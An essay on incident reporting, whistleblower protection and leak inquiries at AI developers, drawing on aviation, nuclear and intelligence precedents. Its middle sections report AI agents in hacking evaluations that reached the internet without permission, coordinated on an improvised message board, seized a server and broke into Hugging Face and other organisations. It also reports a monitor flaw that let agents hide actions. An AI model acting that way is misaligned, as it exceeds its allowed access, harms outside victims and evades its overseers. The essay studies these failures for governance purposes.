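Anyone involved in a flight, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reporter puts her name and phone number on a strip at the top of the form. At least two analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read the report. They may phone her with questions, and if the danger is urgent they alert the FAA or the airport without naming her. Then they return the strip to her, stamped with the date, and keep no record of who she is. They also remove identifying details, such as the airline and the exact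 date, before adding the report to a public database. NASA says it has never broken a reporter's confidence. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

The stamped strip is worth keeping. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still find that she broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension on these conditions:

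- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The immunity therefore works much like a just culture, protecting a pilot who misheard an altitude but not one who flew drunk. Because of the immunity, many people report partly to protect themselves, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong.

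Like the FAA, the security team at an AI developer can punish people who report their own mistakes, because it can remove an engineer's access and recommend her dismissal. Someone without that power, such as the compliance officer, should receive non-urgent reports and remove the names before the security team reads them. When model weights are exposed, this process is too slow and the engineer has to phone the security officer. Her protection then has to come from a written promise that the company will not discipline anyone for an honest error reported within the hour.

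Sharing near misses between companies is harder in security than in aviation, because a report about an unmonitored route to model weights helps thieves as well as other developers. Removing names from the report leaves in the technical details that a thief could use, and there are so few frontier developers that one such detail may identify the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many security details are legitimately confidential. It proposes that outside auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict non-disclosure agreements, and publish a summary. A shared body for near misses could work on similar terms. It would first tell whoever has to fix the flaw, then tell other developers what to look for, and publish only after the fix. The body would become a target, since it would hold a list of every developer's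 weak points.

### Y-12, where everyone knew the camera was broken

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old Catholic nun, and two other peace activists, Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57, cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the outer wall of the building that stores the country's bomb-grade uranium, painted slogans on it, splashed it with human blood and struck it with hammers.

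The sensors on the fence detected the three intruders and set off alarms. But the guards were used to false alarms, and a camera that should have shown them the intruders had not worked for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. The first officer to drive up did not immediately treat the three as a threat.

In a report the following month, the Energy Department's inspector general described "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to the alarms and criticised the site for tolerating broken equipment. Patrols were supposed to make up for broken cameras until they were repaired, but with the patrols in place, repairs no longer seemed urgent and the backlog grew. One contractor maintained the cameras and another employed the guards, so the guards' side could not order repairs to the cameras it relied on. Federal officials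 on the site knew about the backlog but believed they were not supposed to tell the contractors how to do their work.

The guards' employer dismissed the first officer on the scene, which did nothing to fix the cameras. Whether he deserved dismissal is arguable. Three strangers beside the uranium store should have alarmed him, but false alarms were routine at the site, and his colleagues inside the building had also misread the signs.

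An AI developer might have an alert that goes off every night until staff mute it, or a log that stopped recording in March. A control that isn't working should count as a near miss even if no intruder has taken advantage of it. Any temporary replacement should expire after perhaps two weeks, when the company must either repair the control or stop the work it protects.

### What OpenAI noticed before Hugging Face

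OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August 2026, gives enough dates to trace how warnings moved through the company. AI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered |
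| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning, which responders traced to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a software server, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, told its manufacturer about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
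| 17 July | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the test, told Hugging Face and began containment |

OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more gently that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

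The people closest to the agents did notice things, and on 27 June they investigated. But the team that saw the message board in May, the responders in June, and the two employees who e-mailed executives about poor monitoring each knew a different part of what was happening. More than six weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the attack.

The on-call staff let the test run, but a competent colleague might well have done the same, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things. After the attack, OpenAI was still developing its list of behaviours that require escalation, which suggests that the staff had no clear rule for when to stop. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then responders knew that agents had taken over a server, and managers had time to ask what else the agents had been doing.

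Besides moving engineers to security work, OpenAI has promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause or restart a test. The rules will cover what employees notice as well as what the monitors flag. For the most severe alerts, the company now pages staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. That reverses the burden of proof NASA placed on Columbia's engineers. OpenAI also aims to send notifications within 30 minutes, so a dangerous test might run for about an hour after the first sign. It is also working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

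OpenAI calculates that its new monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI designed the monitors knowing what to look for. No independent investigator has published an account of how the company handled the warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one scientist from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI studying the agents' conduct in July. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside their remit. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, though the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

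How the company treats its staff will affect whether the next team speaks up. In October its research leaders promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but they were defending the dismissal of three researchers at the time, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three had helped to investigate the attack.

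### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began the review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all the tests that day. By Friday it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents. It told Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, and began contacting the three victims on Monday. It published its account on Thursday 30 July.

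The cause was an ordinary misunderstanding between the two companies, which left machines that should have been sealed off with internet access. Neither company checked every connection before the tests or watched the logs during them. Each could reasonably have thought that the other had done so, much like the five students who heard the seizure over the intercom.

Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to treat a shared mistake, because if Anthropic and its supplier had argued over who left the connection open, each would have had a reason to hold back its records. It is easier to avoid blaming a supplier than one's own staff, though, and the same post lists several ways in which Anthropic's incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's.

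One of these is that Anthropic found them through a "proactive review". In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, objects that the earliest incident dates from April and went unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The objection seems fair. Anthropic moved quickly, but only after a rival's disclosure gave it a reason to look. Waiting over the weekend to tell the victims is also questionable, because an organisation whose passwords have leaked needs to change them that day.

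A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was more self-critical. It admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that a company-wide security drive begun in April had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic now runs a monitor that can block an escape attempt, end the test and alert a person. It has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, to write down what is in and out of bounds, and to watch the tests as they run. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it had since introduced tests for such misbehaviour, including one that is deliberately misconfigured.

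The August post also describes a smaller failure involving the environments where Anthropic trains its models. Automated monitors flagged some environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers were busy because the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also require reviewers to write down their reasons and have a second person recheck a sample of dismissals each week without seeing the first reviewer's name.

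## Telling a leak from a legitimate disclosure

A researcher who phones the security officer about contractors' access to the company's stored model weights is following the rules. If nobody answers and she sends the same details to a friend at an outside safety group, she may save the weights, or the details may reach a thief who can use them to get in. Her message can be a warning, as she will call it, and also a leak, as the company probably will.

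The controls that protect weights make such disputes more likely. Need-to-know rules limit how many people can judge whether a protection works. The company can see from access logs who has been reading about a weakness, and leak investigators start with people who talk to outsiders. Someone who thinks the company is careless therefore has reason to keep quiet about it. But the company can't excuse everyone who claims to have acted from conscience, because a thief can make the same claim. Information disclosed for honest reasons can also still do harm once a foreign intelligence service has read it in a newspaper.

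Others can check what a person shared, with whom and by what route, so these are easier to judge than motives. In two disputes at OpenAI, however, people have mostly had to argue about motives.

### Aschenbrenner and the 2023 intrusion

A hacker broke into OpenAI's Slack channels early in 2023. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and that he had taken no customer data. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024 from the New York Times, which cited two people familiar with the matter. Those two people presumably had no permission to talk, so their disclosure would count as a leak under a strict rule.

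Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose security memo reached some of OpenAI's directors in 2023, worked on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had first shared the memo with colleagues and a few leaders, and had sent it to directors some weeks afterward, following a serious security incident. He said that human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board, and that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

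OpenAI's stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He told Patel that he had first checked it for sensitive material and that colleagues often sought feedback this way. He said that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 letter in which most of the staff demanded the board's resignation after it removed Sam Altman.

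In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi noted that this was only one side of the story and that OpenAI had not responded in over a week. OpenAI responded in July, when a spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI had dealt with the intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. If so, either a different incident led him to go to the directors or someone has the dates wrong. The Indian Express's sources say he shared the memo after the intrusion, which would fit either version. Without the warning letter or the brainstorming document, outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

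Still, the memo and the brainstorming document raise different questions. Directors oversee the executives, so giving them a memo about security is not a leak if it is sent securely. If HR did warn him for sending it, OpenAI punished an escalation. A company may, however, reasonably forbid staff to send internal documents to outside researchers, and a planning date that looks harmless to the author could interest a competitor. But if managers bring up the memo while dismissing someone over the document, nobody can be sure which one led to the dismissal.

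### The inquiry into the Astra leak

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many recent models write out their intermediate steps in a chain of thought, which staff read for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers had used these chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Astra's design was therefore a valuable secret that also mattered to safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but he too worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

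Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. According to The Wall Street Journal's account, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker. Some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the encrypted app Signal. About a week later, on 1 October, the company summoned the researchers to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

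Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help with it. The two communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal. Balesni was promoting an agreement between AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

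The reasons in the table are the ones the researchers say they heard.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, with the implication that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
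| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately |

The three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed them. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the e-mail itself, which makes her case harder to understand. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as having found a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI has not said publicly which rules the three broke.

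On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. They also said the dismissals were chilling the company's open culture. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the full statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

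### What remains unproven

Nobody has publicly shown that any of the three gave The Information anything. They deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source. Nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views, either. The researchers can point out that they were among the company's most outspoken safety staff, and that an employer with a good case could have put it in writing. But OpenAI had tolerated their criticism until then. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Even thezvi, who is sceptical of the company, accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for not explaining itself publicly.

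Even a sincere leak inquiry will fall hardest on people whose jobs require them to talk to outsiders. Investigators naturally examine people with outside contacts, and a safety researcher who works with evaluators has many. An engineer who spoke once to a reporter, and never to an evaluator, would look much less suspicious.

The disappearing messages are also ambiguous. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", and they limit what someone can learn from a stolen phone. But they also destroy the evidence that would show whether he had shared a secret, so if he did nothing wrong, he can no longer prove it.

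If Wang's account is right, she made an honest mistake and reported it at once, as a company should want its employees to do. She says OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting work. Leaving that access open for almost a year is the same kind of failure as leaving the model store open to contractors, and dismissing the person who opened the message does not fix it.

### Rules the company could have written first

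OpenAI says that its policies were clear. In their letter, the researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". People who had broken a clear rule might also say it was unclear. But talking to such groups was part of Korbak's and Balesni's work, so if they had to guess, other employees probably did too.

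A list of approved outside contacts should give names, subjects and end dates. Such a list would have settled whether Greenblatt counted as part of METR's team while he worked on the logs, and whether Korbak could keep talking to him afterwards. Each contact also needs an approved channel. A sensible channel would encrypt and keep messages, and investigators could read them only if both the compliance officer and a director agreed. The researchers would then not have needed Signal, and investigators could have used the record to clear them or establish what they did.

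Some information, such as weights and passwords, should never leave by any of these channels. This ban should not cover "anything sensitive", because a safety researcher can hardly describe a problem without including something sensitive. The company can give written permission to share other internal material. A two-line e-mail naming the document and its recipient would show whether Balesni's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt also covered sending him the proposal. If a manager doesn't answer a request for permission within, say, three working days, the request should go to the compliance officer. Otherwise, managers could block a disclosure by not replying, even if nobody is willing to refuse it.

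Finally, the company should give anyone it disciplines written reasons that include the rule, the act and the date. It should also send a copy to a director who played no part in the decision, but it need not publish the reasons. Thezvi suggests that Aschenbrenner's claim to have heard an explicit reason made OpenAI look worse, and that this might be affecting how it handles the newer case. That is speculation, but any company's lawyers could conclude that giving explicit reasons is risky, so written reasons have to be compulsory.

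The company also needs a rule for searching personal phones. A phone may hold messages to a lawyer or regulator, or from a colleague who raised a concern in confidence. An outside lawyer could search for messages with one contact between two dates and give investigators only the relevant ones. Staff should know before any inquiry begins whether they may refuse a search and what will happen if they do.

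A manager can still enforce a rule only against people he dislikes. The compliance officer can look for that by checking what happened to others who used Signal. A list of approved contacts also lets a company cut its critics off from outside help, so an employee should never need permission to go to the board, a lawyer or a public official.

### What outside evaluators may see

An outside evaluator is useful for an employee to talk to because she can understand a technical concern and has promised to keep secrets. How useful she is depends on her agreement with the company. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots.

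Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it was giving six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions. METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

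OpenAI had already tried a narrower arrangement, separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

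In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers.

| | Anthropic with METR, October 2026 | OpenAI with METR and Redwood Research, July–August 2026 | OpenAI with Apollo Research, from November 2026 |
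|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Two | Six, for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Internal code and documents, with an escort, on devices that stayed on site | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages it | Some technical staff | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must hear of others before a substantive talk |
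| What the company can hold back | Model architectures, among other categories | Sensitive information, from the published summary | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | No prior approval; METR can describe redactions and say whether it thinks them justified | A broad summary of a 61-page report; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |

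Anthropic's terms are the most generous, but the excluded category includes the subject of the Astra dispute. If an Anthropic engineer thought that a new design made a model's reasoning unreadable, she might be unable to explain why to METR. The company could narrow the exclusion so that she could tell METR the reasoning had become harder to read without describing how the design works. METR could then test the model.

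At OpenAI, an employee who is not on the approved list can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no assessor can read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

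The other agreements are narrower still. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. In thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger calls these good partners and valuable investigations, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to the company's control over whom assessors may interview. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

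AI companies have reason to fear that an evaluator will carry secrets to a rival. One of OpenAI's rules seems a fair response to a related worry, that an evaluator might publish office gossip as fact. Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the evaluator's right to explain such limits in public as essential to the agreement.

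Both companies could add one exception that lets any employee tell an embedded evaluator about a suspected danger or a broken safety commitment without the company learning the employee's name. The evaluator would still be bound by their own promise of secrecy. This would carry some risk, but far less than a disclosure to someone who has made no such promise.

### Immunity for trade secrets

American law protects some disclosures of trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also lets them include trade secrets in court filings that are sealed from the public. The act covers contractors and consultants as well as employees.

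Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements. If an employer leaves it out of an employee's agreement and later sues her under the act, it cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from her.

The immunity has limits. Careless storage of model weights is often legal, so an engineer who reports it to an official may not be reporting a suspected violation. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get evidence, and the engineer may have to prove that it applies. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the insurer Unum continue its suit against an employee who had taken boxes of documents and given them to his lawyer, because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity protected him.

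The act's list of recipients does not include evaluators, outside researchers or journalists. It would not have covered Aschenbrenner's document or Balesni's proposal, if either contained a trade secret. Its structure is still worth adopting, because the employee can know before she speaks whether a recipient is permitted. She should also share only what the official needs. For example, she can report that the contractors can read the model store by describing their access, without copying any files.

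### How intelligence staff report secrets

Intelligence agencies have to handle complaints about matters that the complainant may not discuss even with family. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets their employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress. This includes a serious abuse or a violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about policy.

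The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, an official inside the government who audits and investigates an agency. He has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, he sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general does not find it credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee can go to the committees herself. She must first give notice and follow instructions on how to contact them securely. The agency can therefore control how she delivers the secret, but it isn't supposed to stop her from doing so.

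In 2019 a complaint sent by this route was delayed. On 12 August an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire consulted the Justice Department, which said the complaint was not an urgent concern under the law, and he did not forward it within seven days. Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, and they received it on 25 September after a public dispute. Congress later gave the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

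An AI developer could adopt the deadlines and the right to bypass a manager. It has nobody quite like an inspector general, since its compliance officer works for the executives. A named director with a technical adviser would be closer, especially if the chief executive could not withhold a complaint from the rest of the board. The developer would need to word the exclusion of policy disagreements carefully, so that it covers opinions such as "we are moving too fast" but not factual claims that somebody can investigate, such as "we switched off the monitor to move faster."

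### Going public when other routes fail

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and not to punish people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

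The case for going public is strongest when the people who receive complaints are the ones complained about. A director may also side with the executives, and a regulator may have no power over a danger that is legal. But the employee decides for herself whether the other routes have failed, and if she is wrong, nobody can take back what she published.

A developer could accept that employees have a right to disclose that a danger exists, but not details that would help someone exploit it. An employee whose warnings have gone unanswered might then say publicly that the company had left a serious weakness open for six months, without saying where it is. Her statement might still prompt attackers to look for the weakness, so she should first give a director a written deadline for replying.

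### Deciding by content, recipient and channel

The table combines these rules into one policy for a developer. Every row except the one on trade-secret immunity is a proposal that goes beyond what the law requires. When a document contains several kinds of content, the strictest applicable row governs the whole document, so splitting it is usually better.

| What the employee wants to share | Recipient | Channel | Permission |
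|---|---|---|---|
| An opinion about the company's safety or pace, without internal facts | Anyone | Any | None needed |
| An unfixed weakness, with details | Security officer, then the security chief or the named director | Phone or a restricted reporting system | None needed; staff have a duty to report it |
| A suspected danger or broken safety commitment | Embedded evaluator | In person, or on a company-run channel that hides her name from managers | None needed |
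| Test results, incident records or other internal documents | Approved outside researcher | Encrypted company channel that keeps messages | Written, naming the document and recipient |
| Model architecture or training methods | Embedded evaluator who needs them for a specific test | On site, on a company device | Written, for that test |
| A trade secret needed to report a suspected violation of law | Government official or lawyer | In confidence, or in a sealed court filing | None needed; US law gives immunity from trade-secret liability |
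| The existence of a serious danger, after internal routes have failed | The public | A statement without technical details or copied documents | None needed once the director's deadline has passed |
| Weights, passwords or secret keys | Only staff whose work requires them | Controlled systems only | Nobody can authorise disclosure outside the company |
| Any other confidential material | Journalist, competitor or unapproved outsider | None | Treat as a leak, whatever the motive |

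## Protecting people who raise concerns from retaliation

Retaliation is any harm to a person's job, pay, prospects or reputation because they raised a concern. Rules about what employees may share are of little use if their managers can punish them for sharing it. Suppose an evaluation researcher reports that contractors have access to the model store, and the security officer removes it. This annoys the senior engineer who runs the store. The researcher's manager needs that engineer's goodwill and also writes her performance review, so he has both a motive and a way to retaliate. Managers who retaliate seldom admit it, and some don't realize they are doing it.

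### What retaliation looks like

Dismissal is the obvious form. A manager also has quieter ones, and each has an innocent explanation that is sometimes true.

| Form | How a manager might explain it | What would help to test the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Poor work, or a reorganisation | Reviews from before the report, and who else lost a job |
| Lost access or less computing time | Need-to-know, or a shortage of chips | Whether others in the same role lost it too |
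| A stalled promotion or a poor rating | She isn't ready yet | Ratings by earlier managers |
| Exclusion from projects and meetings | Small teams move faster | Invitation lists before and after the report |
| A threat to equity, meaning her stake in the company | Standard terms for people who leave | What others who left on those terms kept |
| An investigation of the reporter | A routine leak inquiry | Whether others who did the same thing faced one |

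Losing access matters more at an AI developer than in most offices. A researcher can't run experiments without computing time, so a manager who halves it can cause delays and later cite them to justify a poor rating. The manager can also present retaliation as a security measure, because need-to-know rules require removing access that people don't need.

Foreign employees have more to lose. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another employer, change her status or leave the country. She may worry about this even if her manager never mentions her visa.

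### Why other people fall silent

The chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they saw, or believe they saw, someone else punished for speaking up. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in equity and thinks reporting a security weakness carries a 5% chance of losing it. By her estimate, the report has an expected cost to her of $100,000, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Her estimate may be far too high, but she will still base her decision on it.

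Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from raising concerns. After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three advocates, presented the case as a warning about self-policing. An employee who can't tell whether the researchers or OpenAI are right may still decide to stay silent.

### Millstone's engineers

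The best-documented case of a company that had to repair this kind of damage comes from the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. Northeast Utilities was the main owner of the plant's three reactors and ran them through its nuclear subsidiary. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer at the company, noticed that workers refuelling Unit 1 moved all of its hot fuel into a storage pool at once. The safety analysis behind the reactor's licence assumed that they would normally move about a third. If the pool's cooling failed, the extra heat might boil the water. Galatis pressed his managers about the problem, went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and in March 1996 appeared on the cover of Time magazine. He said he had faced subtle harassment.

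A case file released by the NRC, with the engineer's name redacted, shows how a dispute of this kind escalated even though the company had several chances to settle it internally. The engineer wrote to an executive that the company's answers did not satisfy him and that he might go to the regulator. He indicated that an independent review of the spent fuel might satisfy him. He later wrote that the company's task force was not addressing his concerns, and took them to the company's internal concerns programme and to the regulator.

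The NRC had already fined Northeast $100,000 in 1993 over its treatment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported faulty pressure instruments. The company knew it had a wider problem, because its own studies kept finding one. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) summarises these studies. From 1991 onwards, internal reviews found that managers left problems unresolved and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns rather than reward them. In January 1996 another internal review found many of the same faults, and added that managers were generally unable to admit when they were wrong.

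The NRC's own review covered ten years, during which Millstone staff brought the agency an average of 42 allegations a year. This suggested that they had little faith in the company's channels for raising concerns. Staff also believed that the managers responsible for discrimination had not been properly disciplined. When inspectors later found a great many defects at all three reactors, the NRC inferred that some employees had been reluctant to report them.

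An engineer who takes a concern outside the company relies on the regulator to act, and here the regulator had failed too. Its inspector general found that NRC staff had known about the fuel transfers at Unit 1 and had not enforced the licence. A Connecticut state nuclear advisory council criticised both the company and the NRC for failing to respond promptly and properly to employees' concerns.

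### What the regulator required before restart

All three reactors were shut by the end of March 1996. In August the NRC ordered the company to hire independent engineers to check its repairs to the plants' design and management. The October order dealt with how it treated its staff. Before any reactor could restart, the company had to do the following:

- Within 30 days, propose an outside group to oversee it. Nobody in the group could have worked on the activities it would be overseeing, and the NRC had to approve the choice.
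- Within 60 days, submit a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them, and start to carry it out.
- Give the group free access to the site, so that it could audit harassment cases and survey the staff.
- Reply to each of the group's recommendations.

The group reported at least quarterly to the company and the NRC at the same time, so the company could not soften a report before the regulator saw it. If a worker brought the group a safety concern, the group had to encourage the worker to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker would do neither, the group passed the concern to the NRC and protected their identity.

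The NRC approved a firm called Little Harbor Consultants. Northeast hired more staff for its concerns programme and divided their work into receiving, sorting and investigating reports. It trained managers, surveyed employees about their leaders, and set up a panel of ordinary employees to assess the programme. The NRC authorised Unit 3 to restart in June 1998, more than two years after it shut, on condition that Little Harbor stayed. Unit 2 followed in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again.

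*Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) explains why the NRC's staff thought the oversight could end. Surveys and interviews found that the overwhelming majority of employees were willing to raise concerns, and a strong majority of those who had used the concerns programme would use it again. Allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially in the previous four or five months. The staff still saw "some fragility" in the reforms. That concern was justified, because a case of possible retaliation had arisen among employees who worked on motor-operated valves in the summer of 1997, when the overseers were already on site.

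Little Harbor's contract barred it from any other work for Northeast Utilities for 12 months after the order ended, so that it would have no reason to flatter its client. Northeast then asked to drop this clause and keep the firm on for periodic checks. The NRC's staff did not object, and local residents had said they wanted Little Harbor to stay. But the next overseer will know that a client can reward favorable reports with more work.

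Millstone is a single case, and its owner had an unusually strong reason to produce good survey results, since it could not sell electricity from the site until the regulator was satisfied. No regulator holds that power over an AI developer's next model, but the developer's board of directors does, and it could withhold approval for a large training run until an outside group reports that staff feel safe raising concerns.

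### Reviewing discipline before it happens

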